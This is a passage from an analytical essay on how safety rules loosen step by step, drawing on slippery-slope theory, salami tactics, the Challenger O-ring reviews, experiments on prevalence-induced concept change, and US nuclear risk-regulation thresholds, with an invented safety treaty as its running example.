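Precedent can also loosen a rule further than any of the judges applying it would like. Lister describes two judges, Anna and Bob, who each accept the other's rulings. In a treaty version of the example, Anna decides that the treaty was never aimed at people who know how to contain a dangerous system. She exempts the public laboratories on that principle and believes it goes no further. Bob would not have adopted the principle, but he has to follow it, and he reads it as plainly covering companies with good safety teams, so he exempts them as well. Anna would have preferred to stop at the laboratories, and Bob would have preferred to keep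 the original rule.

Courts and committees also extend rules by treating a new case like the precedent it resembles, and the new case then becomes a precedent too. The survey repeats the philosopher Nelson Goodman's explanation of why experts accepted Han van Meegeren's increasingly clumsy forgeries of Vermeer. The experts compared each new picture with a set of "Vermeers" that already included his earlier fakes, so their baseline shifted with each forgery they accepted. The late fakes looked awful only after someone removed all the fakes from the set.

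In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman look more closely at what makes two cases alike. Every rule picks out a few features of a situation and ignores the rest. The rule that the driver behind pays for a rear-end collision ignores the colour of the cars and whether the radio was on. A theory, stated or not, determines which features matter, and that theory can change partway through a chain of comparisons. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because of its shape, but this doesn't make an orange like a cigar.

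The treaty's three laboratories were public, sealed, and staffed by specialists. The year 7 amendment relied on the laboratories having specialists, so it seemed natural to include companies that had specialists too. The year 9 amendment relied on their doing science, and scientists need to share their results. By then, none of the reasons the original exception had been modest still applied.

Rizzo and Whitman write that an economist might object that slippery slope arguments treat later decision-makers as automata. If B is bad, the objection goes, people can refuse it when it comes up. Volokh replies that the "we" who adopt A are often not the people who will decide on B. *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes another critic, Rick Hills, who says that there are plenty of "conceptual ledges" to rest on. Such stopping points do exist, but our assembly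 had a clear one at the exemption, and two-thirds of its members voted to go past it.

Another objection is that if the first step leads to a bad end, that should count against it from the beginning, so it should never have looked attractive. The forward-looking moderates reasoned this way. Voters can do the same only if they can see where the step leads, and Volokh notes that the interest groups behind a proposal often know more about that than voters do.

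A stronger objection is that later generations may accept the outcome we warn about because they know something we don't, in which case the warning just privileges today's opinions. In 1999 the Vermont Supreme Court held that same-sex couples were entitled to the benefits of marriage. The state had defended the old rule partly as a way of giving children both male and female role models, but the court answered that the legislature had undercut this reason by letting same-sex couples adopt. Volokh says that the people who had warned of such a slide, and been ridiculed for it, were right about the facts. He adds that many people think the slide was good. So evidence that one change will lead to another doesn't show that the result will be bad. With rules against catastrophe, later generations are unlikely to decide that an engineered pandemic is acceptable, but they may well learn that a rule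 was not preventing one.

The Vermont case also suggests that each exemption from a safety rule weakens the official reason for the remaining restrictions. Once the treaty allows runs of 500 units in some buildings, its inspectors will find it harder to argue that a run of 150 in another is intolerable.

### What people learn from a rule

An amendment can also change what people believe. Most voters have no time to study whether a substance or a machine is dangerous, so they take the law as a clue, which Volokh calls the *is-ought heuristic*. In his example, somebody who knows nothing about the drug peyote except that Congress has banned it can sensibly guess that it is harmful. After an exemption has been in force for five years, the same reasoning leads people to assume that the exempted activity and similar ones are fairly safe.

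Volokh conjectures that the effect is strongest when the subject is complex, few people feel strongly about it, and the public trusts the institution that made the rule. If he is right, technical safety rules are especially vulnerable to it, because they often meet all three conditions.

People also tend to remember a decision without its qualifications. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. It reasoned that the numbers reveal little about the conversation, that the caller has handed them to the telephone company, and that callers know the company keeps records because they see their long-distance calls on the monthly bill. In 2001, when Congress debated whether to let the government track e-mail addresses and visits to web pages in the same way, both sides treated the telephone ruling as settled. The reason about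 monthly bills, which does not apply to the internet, had dropped out of the discussion. A safety exemption can lose its conditions one at a time in the same way, as the treaty's did.

An amendment also changes which options look extreme. In one experiment that Volokh describes, people choosing between a basic camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people chose the mid-priced camera over the basic one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a proposal for a cap of 1,000 units looks extreme when the current cap is 100, but moderate when the cap is 500 and someone else is asking for 5,000. Laboratory work on habituation suggests that people's standards can shift even without such a contrast.

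People sometimes draw the wrong lesson from experience. If crime falls after a new law, voters credit the law, although crime may have fallen for other reasons. The people best placed to evaluate an amendment are often those who backed it, and its benefits usually show up sooner than its costs. Volokh advises opponents of B to insist on a sound method of evaluation while A is under debate and they still have votes to trade. The treaty's delegates could have asked in year 3 what evidence would show that the higher cap had been a mistake, since a few years without incident would not settle the question.

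Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, observes that slippery slope arguments exploit our imperfect ability to draw distinctions and stick to them. But then we must also be imperfect at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. If we allow ourselves the good ones, we will end up accepting bad ones, so by the same logic we should use none at all. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, similarly complains that people find these arguments persuasive even when the details are vague or missing.

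Some evidence counts against Enoch's argument. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes experiments in which participants found a slope argument more convincing the more its first and last steps resembled each other. The psychologists who ran them concluded that people can tell likely slides from unlikely ones. The survey also cautions that people disagree about which cases are alike, especially in moral questions. Enoch's argument seems strongest against a bare warning that "this will lead to that". It has much less force against slopes driven by costs or votes, since the voters in our assembly who switched to repeal never mistook it for the exemption.

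### Too small to fight over

Sometimes an amendment passes because hardly anyone looks at it. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban will do much for or against gun rights, so the usual response is "I don't much care". Voters have limited time and prefer to spend it on big changes. Journalists like novelty, so they are reluctant to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series. If a change seems small enough, people, including legislators, defer to the experts or officials they generally trust.

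This deference favours whatever trusted institutions propose and whatever a committed minority wants enough to keep asking for, whether or not it loosens the rules. In safety regulation that minority is usually the industry. A company that would save a million dollars a year from a change in a test method will send three specialists to the meeting, while the people the test protects each gain too little safety from it to send anyone.

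Delegates also hesitate to object because they like to appear reasonable, and fighting a two-page technical revision looks petty. When a rule's supporters care about seeming moderate and its opponents don't, Volokh expects the opponents to win most of the small contests. He therefore suggests a rebuttable presumption against even small changes in areas that matter, so that a proposal must offer clear benefits and not just do little harm. This presumption would block some harmless improvements with modest benefits.

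### Power and momentum

Some amendments change who has power. Suppose 100 countries vote on whether to abolish a safety treaty, and 40 of them host companies that the treaty restricts. Three-quarters of the host countries favour abolition, as do a quarter of the rest, so abolition fails with 30 + 15 = 45 votes. An exemption then lets small companies operate under light supervision, and over ten years the industry spreads to 20 more countries. Now the hosts supply 45 votes and the others 10, and abolition passes with 55. The exemption has moved 20 countries into the group that profits from abolition, without changing anyone's attitude to risk. Volokh makes a similar calculation for gun owners, whose numbers might fall if a law made guns harder to buy. He also points out that legalising marijuana sales would create an industry with money to lobby against a ban on its advertising.

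A victory can matter even if it transfers no power, because politicians rarely know how strong a movement is and treat a recent win as evidence. In 1923 New York repealed its state law enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Volokh quotes a history that says the repeal gave the ban's opponents "a tremendous psychological lift", since nobody had beaten the prohibitionists before. Volunteers and donors also prefer contests that they might win, so looking stronger may soon make a movement stronger. Movements also rarely disband after a victory, partly because their staff would lose their jobs.

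It does not follow that defenders of a rule should fight every amendment. Slopes can run both ways. If a rule is so rigid that it enrages people, refusing a modest exemption may make full repeal more likely, and that is a common argument for compromise. Let *a* be the good that A does on its own, *b* the harm of B, *p* the chance of B if A passes, and *q* the chance of B if A fails. Supporting A makes sense if

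a > (p − q) × b.

Suppose amendment A has a benefit of a = 2, and a later amendment B would do harm of b = 50. The chance that B passes is p = 10% if A is adopted and q if A is refused. If q is 4%, adopting A adds (p − q)b = 3 in expected harm, so A is not worth it. If refusing A would annoy enough people to raise q to 8%, the added harm is 1 and A is worth adopting. People who argue about slippery slopes tend to debate the size of p and overlook q.

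### Slices taken on purpose

The process described so far doesn't require a plan. In salami tactics, someone plans the loosening, or at least wants more of it, and takes care never to present what Schelling, quoted in *Salami Tactics*, called "a sudden, dramatic challenge".

In a simple model, a company seeks ten amendments that each loosen a safety rule. The rule's defenders lose 3 units from each amendment, but they would lose 5 units of time, money and goodwill by blocking it. They lose less by giving way each time, so they accept all ten and lose 30 units.

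One early fight, at a loss of 5, would not save the remaining slices if the company can simply come back with the next request. Everyone can see that the defenders will let the tenth and last slice go, because giving it up loses them 3 and fighting loses them 5. Blocking the ninth would therefore not protect the tenth, so they may as well let the ninth go too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. The defenders can avoid this only if they can block the whole series with one decision, for example by fixing a limit on the total, or if the company cannot be sure that they reason this way.

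In practice the defenders are also unsure how many slices the company wants. Suppose that blocking the first slice would end the matter, and that the company wants all ten slices with probability *p* and otherwise just one. Blocking saves 3 + 27p on average and costs 5, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above about 7%. The defenders should therefore refuse a single slice that they would otherwise allow, unless they are at least 93% sure that it is the last. This gives some support to what Volokh calls the *ad hominem heuristic*, a presumption against even modest proposals from groups that openly want much more. He concedes that the heuristic can sour public debate by leading people to attack each other's motives.

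Schelling was especially interested in what the other side infers from a concession. He imagined that the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then fought with full force when it reached for Texas. The Soviets, he joked, "could sue for breach of promise", because the United States had virtually told them they could have Texas by letting them into California. He concluded that a commitment depends on what the other side expects, and that nobody can back out of one without discrediting the others.

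He also thought that some commitments fail once they become matters of degree. A country can call its homeland inviolable only if everyone knows exactly where the homeland is. When the Soviet bloc acquired distant and loosely attached members such as Cuba, its threats to defend each member became open to question. A treaty with one cap for everybody has a somewhat similar clarity. Once it adds exempt laboratories, qualified companies and approved partners, an inspector who objects to a particular run has to explain which level of protection applies.

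### Concessions that strengthen the other side

In the model of ten slices, the company is no stronger after the ninth slice than before the first, but in practice it often would be. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analyses two states that share a territory. In each round one state announces a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land in one round is weaker in the next. War damages both states, and the loser disappears.

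Fearon shows that if the land is finely divisible and the odds of winning change smoothly with territory, a state in this position will give up land rather than fight early, before it grows too weak. The state making the demands asks each time for just enough to leave the other indifferent between accepting and fighting. The other accepts because it gets another round of peace on the land it keeps.

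Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, a war does each side damage equal to the value of holding the whole territory for one round, and both sides value the next round at nine-tenths of the current one. Under Fearon's formula, one state then demands exactly 1% of the territory in every round. If the land is evenly split at the start, that state holds 90% after 40 rounds, and the other state would not have gained by fighting in any of them.

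The outcome depends on how much each concession adds to the winner's strength. If an extra 1% of land improves the odds by only half a percentage point across the middle of the range, with everything else unchanged, the concessions get smaller and the division settles at 70 to 30. Fearon calls this condition defence dominance and finds that it leads to a stable balance from almost any starting point. If land adds a great deal to military strength, the larger state eventually takes all or nearly all of the smaller one.

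Fearon suggests that the same problem arises among firms dividing a market and among parties designing an electoral system. It should also arise with a safety treaty, where withdrawal takes the place of war. A country with no advanced laboratories loses a lot by leaving, since it gives up the treaty's protection and has little to build with. Once an exemption has given it laboratories, trained staff and a stock of computers, its threat to leave is more credible, and it can ask for more. By this reasoning, the delegates should have worried more about what the holders of the year 1 exemption would own by year 7 than about the number of units in the exemption. An amendment that lets a country buy finished medicines from an exempt laboratory might bring most of the same benefits without strengthening that country's position in the next negotiation.

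Fearon calls the bargaining in his model efficient because nobody goes to war, but the outcome can still be bad for other people if the two sides are bargaining over those people's safety. He also finds an exception in which war can occur. If the territory includes a mountain range or a river, control of the far side may give a state a sudden jump in strength. The weaker state may then prefer to fight at that line, because no small concession is available there and the stronger state cannot commit itself not to demand more once it is across. The treaty had such a line at its danger level of about 2,000 units. Delegates who were willing to compromise everywhere else had good reason to oppose the year 6 amendment, which crossed that line.

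## How reviewers get used to lower standards

In Volokh's account, voters treat a law as evidence of what is safe. Reviewers have more accessible evidence in the cases they have already approved. Each approval shifts their idea of what is normal, just as each fake the Vermeer experts accepted shifted their idea of what a Vermeer looks like.

How far the standard moves depends on how many past cases the reviewer remembers. Suppose a reviewer approves any request up to 10% above what seems normal, and applicants always ask for the full 10%. If "normal" means the last approved case, the limit goes from 100 to 110, then to 121, and reaches 214 at the eighth approval, though no single increase is more than 10%. If "normal" means the average of everything accepted so far, including the original 100, the eighth approval is for only 130.

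Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence on how long people remember what was normal. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, they analysed about two billion Twitter posts from the United States to see when people remarked on the weather. People commented more when temperatures were unusual, but the increase was smaller where they had recently had similar weather. The pattern fitted best if people took as normal the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. People still minded extreme temperatures, which continued to make the tone of their posts more negative. The figure may not carry over to committees, because nobody approves the weather. If it did, the treaty delegates in year 9 would have based their sense of normal on the rules of years 1 to 7, and no longer on the original treaty.

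### Judging a number that creeps up

The best-known experiments on gradual change are no longer reliable evidence. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and asked them to approve or reject it. Approvers signed a statement that the estimate was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of whatever they approved, and risked a $5 fine in the one round in ten that a computer checked. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the rest, they rose by 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%, a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

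Three more studies, with 74, 148 and 65 people, had similar results. In the last, approvers earned a dollar for each correct judgement, so they gained nothing by approving inflated estimates. The gradual group still approved 19% of them, while the abrupt group approved 3%. Even if we accept these results, it isn't clear that anyone's standards had slipped. When participants in the second study had to estimate the money themselves, the gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23, so some people in the gradual group may have lost track of how much the jar held.

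The larger problem is the data. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the behavioural scientists Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) set out evidence of fraud in four other papers that Francesca Gino co-wrote. According to the podcast *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*, Harvard concluded that she had "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly" committed research misconduct. The university dismissed her in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data and sued Harvard.

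The 2009 paper was not one of those four. But on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record what they know about their joint data, Max Bazerman reports that she was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. He also says that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The site's organizers do not vet these answers. Still, a failed replication involving one of the original authors is reason enough to set the percentages aside.

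Some newer work suggests that gradual change does affect the person misbehaving. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which gradual change was one of several conditions that helped turn occasional cheating into continuous cheating. But these experiments tested cheaters, not their reviewers, so there is now little direct experimental evidence that reviewers miss a slow decline they would have caught if it had been sudden.

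### When violations become rare, or common

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the mix of cases people judged. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students a thousand dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In another study, 84 students judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and they became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

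When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. By analogy, a committee that receives more and more risky requests would regard fewer of the borderline ones as risky. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to a series of loosening amendments, but the study had 22 participants and used only dots. The effect can also run in the opposite direction. In a related experiment, reviewers became stricter when unethical proposals became rare, so a safety body that rarely sees a dangerous proposal might start objecting to harmless ones.

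Two of their other findings are relevant to remedies. A sudden drop in the number of blue dots shifted judgements about as much as a gradual one, so the shift depended on the mix of cases, not the speed of change. Telling people to stay consistent did not prevent the shift, and a cash prize for consistency reduced it by nearly a third on the scale of the statistical model.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced the colour result in two experiments, but the result depends on whether people get feedback. For *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) published their plan in advance, recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 51. Without feedback, participants again widened their definition of blue as blue dots became rare. When a message after each dot told them whether they had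 been right, they narrowed it and missed more of the blue dots. In a pilot, the widening was about 0.6 standard deviations and the narrowing about 1.2. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the widening disappeared among people who had done the feedback half first.

The same split is less clear in realistic tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. People became reluctant to report a rare target when they got feedback, but their standards did not reliably shift in either direction when they got none. Experts behaved like novices in the blood-cell study, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. When people search pictures for a target, making it rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

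Real safety reviewers get lopsided feedback. A company that receives an unnecessary refusal will complain and prove that its plan was harmless. If reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous plan, they usually hear nothing, because most dangerous plans don't cause an accident in any given year. They therefore learn mainly about their false alarms, and the experiments suggest that they will respond by raising fewer alarms. I am extrapolating from laboratory results here, and no one has tested this on review committees.

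Continuing to show reviewers old or extreme cases may help. Albrecht and Spektor note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari later reduced or removed the colour shift by including more extreme examples of the category that was becoming rare. They attribute this to people judging a case by its position among the others they have seen. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar method for searches, in which a short block with many targets and immediate feedback makes people more alert in the long blocks that follow. An inspectorate could do this by planting breaches for its own staff to find.

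Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on the colour task. It favoured whichever category had become common and missed 39% of the items in the rare one. Replacing human reviewers with software may therefore change the direction of the error without removing it.

### The O-rings of the space shuttle

Laboratory sessions last about an hour, too short to show loosening that takes years. The most detailed record of reviewers getting used to a danger comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A primary and a backup rubber O-ring sealed each joint between the segments of its two booster rockets against burning gas. The design was meant to keep all gas from reaching the rings.

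In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan followed the boosters' O-rings through the flight readiness reviews, the formal meetings held before every launch. At these meetings, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and then several levels of NASA managers certified that the boosters were fit to fly.

| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Why the reviewers accepted it |
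|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Engineers blamed holes in the protective putty and worked on how to apply it |
| February 1984 | Burns in two joints, up to 0.040 inches deep | They calculated that no burn could exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring cut to 0.095 inches still sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas got past two primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Such cold was very rare in Florida, and the backup rings would hold |
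| April 1985 | A primary ring burned 0.171 inches deep and never sealed, and gas damaged the backup | They blamed a faulty ring that the leak test before launch had missed, and raised the test pressure |

At first, any burn on the space shuttle's O-rings was a departure from the design. By 1984 a burn was acceptable up to a calculated limit, and by early 1985 gas could pass the first ring because there was a second. After a flight that April, NASA formally barred further launches until the problem was solved, but a manager then waived the restriction before each flight. High-pressure leak tests, one of the remedies, probably made the problem worse, because they could blow holes in the putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found damage to the main joints between segments on only one of the first nine flights, but on more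 than half of the flights after the test pressure for those joints rose to its highest level.

The night before the Challenger launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. That was the rings' temperature on the January 1985 flight, so even the people objecting took their limit from a flight on which the rings had been damaged. NASA managers pointed out that earlier reviews had accepted the joint without any temperature limit. The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation.

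Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. A sign of danger appears, and engineers officially record it as a new risk, investigate it, and officially accept it. The accepted condition then becomes the standard for judging the next sign. Vaughan argued that managers followed the review rules closely, and that the written justifications accumulated because they did. She rejected the popular view that they knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, more review may not prevent loosening.

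Her second concept, *structural secrecy*, explains why senior managers did not stop it. Organisations divide work among specialists and shorten reports on the way up, so the people with authority see little of the evidence even if nobody hides anything. When the January 1985 damage reached NASA's top review, a line on a chart listed it as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", and cited a review from the year before. A changelog that omits a weakened commitment similarly keeps its readers from seeing the change.

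The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reached a similar conclusion in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that the criteria in flight readiness reviews often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness", because people took a safe flight as proof that the same risk was safe to take again. He particularly criticized the claim of a safety factor of three, which was based on the fact that rings had burned a third of the way to the depth at which they would fail. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack.

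Richard Feynman found one group at NASA that had not relaxed its standards. The team that checked the shuttle's flight software treated every error it found in final testing as a serious failure and looked for its cause. Managers had suggested cutting these expensive tests because the software had such a good record.

### Cost, effort and the edge

Rasmussen's 1997 paper, cited earlier for layered defences, gives a general model of why such pressure keeps returning. He pictured an organisation's everyday work as a point moving inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to move the point towards the unsafe edge. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while somebody keeps it up.

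People vary their methods all the time, so once the work is close to the limit of what is safe, some ordinary variation will eventually cross it. Rasmussen concluded that blaming the final act is misguided, because if that act had not caused the accident, another soon would have. This suggests that a warmer morning on 28 January would have saved that shuttle crew without making the programme much safer.

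The model does not quantify how fast the point moves or how far away the edge is. It is also hard to refute, because an organisation that has had no accident may be safe or may not have reached the edge yet. I would use it as a list of pressures to look for, not as a forecast.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

The reviewers saw a few O-ring reports among a great many other anomalies, most of which they also accepted without anyone getting hurt. They never saw the four-row table that makes the drift look obvious. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who know how events turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who don't, and also change their minds about which facts were relevant.

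Researchers also face a selection problem, because they study organisations that had disasters. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 organisations relax some safety standard over a decade, and each organisation has a 2% chance of a disaster whether or not it relaxes one. There will be about 20 disasters, 18 of them in organisations that had relaxed a standard, so investigators will find drift in 90% of their cases. If relaxing instead triples the risk to 6%, they will find drift in 54 disasters out of 56, or 96%. Anyone who reads only accident reports would struggle to tell whether relaxing standards raises the risk.

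Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch. They compared the temperatures of only the seven flights with O-ring damage in the booster joints, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no clear trend. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

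William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, defend organisations that relax their safety margins. Engineers add extra margin because they are unsure how much they need. Trimming it as they gain experience is a normal way to find out, and people call it efficiency when it works.

I don't think these objections overturn Vaughan's account of how the standard moved. She relied heavily on documents written before the accident, some by people who saw the danger at the time. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Her account also fitted a later disaster. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing, and investigators found that managers had come to treat foam strikes, which the design forbade, as a maintenance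 matter. But that is only one more case, from the same organisation, and investigators looked into it because the shuttle was lost.

The histories cannot show how likely a relaxed standard is to lead to disaster. To estimate that, someone would have to list every waiver an industry granted in a given year and follow them all, including those where nothing happened.

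## Nuclear power: permitting small increases in risk and tracking their total

Nuclear power is a good industry to search for such a list, because its engineers estimate a plant's risk before and after a change. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts start with an event such as a broken pipe and trace what could happen next, depending on which pumps and valves work and whether operators respond correctly. They estimate how often each chain of events would occur, then add up the frequencies of those that badly damage the reactor core to get the *core damage frequency*. If it is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 100 such reactors would be expected to have about one core damage accident a century. Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. Analysts therefore also estimate the frequency of a large early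 release, one that escapes before emergency measures can protect the people nearby.

An older kind of analysis uses safety margins. Engineers calculate how the plant would behave in a few severe accidents and compare the results with fixed limits. After a large pipe break, for instance, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 1,204°C. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) divides the margin into two parts. The company may use the part between the plant's calculated temperature and the limit, while the regulator controls the part between the limit and the point of failure. A company can therefore use up much of a plant's margin without breaking any rule.

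### From no increase to a very small one

In 1997 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, was drafting guidance on how companies could use risk estimates to justify changes to a plant. The draft guideline for the risk of core damage was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A plant above that level could propose only changes that lowered its risk or were "risk-neutral". In *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, Callan (1997) asked the commissioners on behalf of the agency's staff to relax this restriction.

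The staff's reasons were mostly practical. They and the companies were spending a lot of work on changes whose effect on risk was too small to estimate meaningfully. "Risk-neutral" was also hard to apply, because a change that looked neutral might really be a tiny increase. Industry commenters added that many plants would exceed the guideline once they counted every kind of accident, including those during shutdown, so the restriction gave companies a reason not to count them all. This last point is a strong argument for some loosening, because a limit that penalises companies for measuring their risk fully may leave the regulator knowing less than a looser one would.

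The staff proposed allowing any plant, even one above the guidelines, to make "very small" increases in risk. These were increases of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year for core damage and less than 1 in 10 million for large early releases, each 1% of the corresponding guideline. The staff conceded that plants above the guidelines could now move further away from them, "albeit in very small increments". They also thought the threshold was about the limit of what the models could resolve, since minor choices in the calculation could easily shift the result by more.

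But 100 increases of 1 in a million add up to 1 in 10,000, which equals the guideline. A plant that started at the guideline would end with twice the risk. For an imaginary fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years, the hazard formula gives a 33% chance of at least one core damage accident at the guideline and a 55% chance at twice the guideline.

Increases in risk that are too small for the models to resolve individually can still be detected in total, because the increases add up while errors in the estimates partly cancel. Suppose each of 100 changes raises the risk by 1 in a million, and each estimate is wrong by about that much in either direction, with independent errors. The real increases would total 100 in a million, while the total error would be about 10 in a million. The overall increase would therefore be clear, provided that somebody calculated it.

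Callan's staff seem to have understood this. They recommended the new threshold "provided a cumulative acceptance guideline is established and the cumulative effect is tracked" and said they intended to monitor the total themselves. The threshold went into the Commission's guidance the following year.

### Three regions and a running total

The third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), divides proposed increases in risk into three regions.

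| Region | Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 in a million | Consider the change whether or not anyone has calculated the plant's total |
| II | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Consider it only if the company can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Do not normally consider it |

For large early releases, every figure is one tenth as large. The Commission deliberately keeps the boundaries imprecise, and reviewers examine proposals near them more closely. A change also has to leave the plant with several layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and the company has to monitor its effects afterwards. The Commission said it could in theory have allowed any increase that still left the public adequately protected, but it chose to allow only small ones because the estimates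 are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

The guideline ceiling of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, applies to increases in Region II but not to very small ones, so a company could avoid it by splitting up a change. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 120 in a million, and the company proposes a change that would add 4 in a million. Reviewers would not normally consider it. If the company split the change into five parts, each adding 0.8 in a million, every part would count as very small. The guide gives reviewers some protection against this. If they see signs that a plant's total is considerably higher than the guideline, they should focus on ways to reduce that total. They can also consider the changes together.

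Companies may submit several changes as a bundle. To avoid being misled, reviewers judge the changes both one by one and together. A company should not offset an increase in danger from a fairly common event, such as a burst steam generator tube, with a decrease in danger from a rare one, such as an earthquake. Nor should a bundle create significant new kinds of accident. If the company later modifies part of an approved bundle, it has to address whether the change would make the original bundle unacceptable. If the invented treaty had included a similar requirement, then when the delegates opened the laboratories' exemption to companies in year 7, they would have had to ask whether the exemption they approved in year 1 was still acceptable.

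When a company proposes changes separately, it should explain the latest one in light of the earlier ones. Ideally, its risk model already includes the earlier changes. For any that the model does not yet include, the company should list the calculated increase in risk, the equipment affected, and any promises it made in return. It may also list past changes that reduced risk. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says such tracking would help show that a company does not use risk assessment just "to systematically increase risk".

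The tracking is weaker than it sounds. Once the model includes an old change, it becomes part of the baseline and drops off the required list. Its effect remains in the plant's total risk, but a company seeking a very small increase doesn't have to calculate that total. The company does have to discuss the cumulative effect of its earlier changes and the trend in the plant's risk if the figures approach the guidelines. But the guide sets no numerical limit on the sum of very small increases, although the staff had made a cumulative guideline a condition of allowing them.

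The wording of the main principle also changed. The 1997 draft required proposed increases "and their cumulative effect" to be small. The 2018 principle requires only that the increases be small, and the guide mentions their cumulative effect further down, among the staff's expectations. Companies use the guide voluntarily, so its advice on tracking does not have the force of a regulation.

### Changes a plant can make without asking

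Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers only changes that need the Commission's approval. Since 1962 a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, has let companies make some changes to their plants and procedures without it. Under the rule's old wording, they needed approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident analysed in the plant's safety report. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) amended the rule to require approval only for "more than a minimal increase".

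The Commission argued that a strict reading of the old words burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. It also thought the original safety analyses were cautious enough to absorb minimal variations. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own association, recalled in *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) that companies had withdrawn some beneficial changes to avoid the burden of applying. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, also supported the new word in *SECY-99-054, "Plans for Final Rule"* (1999) and observed that the revision removed a "zero risk" constraint.

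Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, told the commissioners that the staff had failed to find a meaningful number for "minimal" that would suit every accident. He added that reviewers who judged a change without calculations could not in practice distinguish "minimal" from "negligible". Schauer and Lister worried about vague words like this, although the Commission and the industry later attached numbers to "minimal".

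Under the industry's guidelines, a company that calculates the frequency of an accident may raise it by up to 10% of its value before the change. It may as much as double the likelihood that a piece of equipment will malfunction. The Commission itself set the limit on increases in the radiation dose that people would receive in an accident. A change may use up to 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal maximum. Over repeated changes, the increases allowed by these two 10% rules accumulate very differently.

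| Changes, each using its full 10% | Accident frequency, compared with the start | Share of the original dose gap used up |
|---|---|---|
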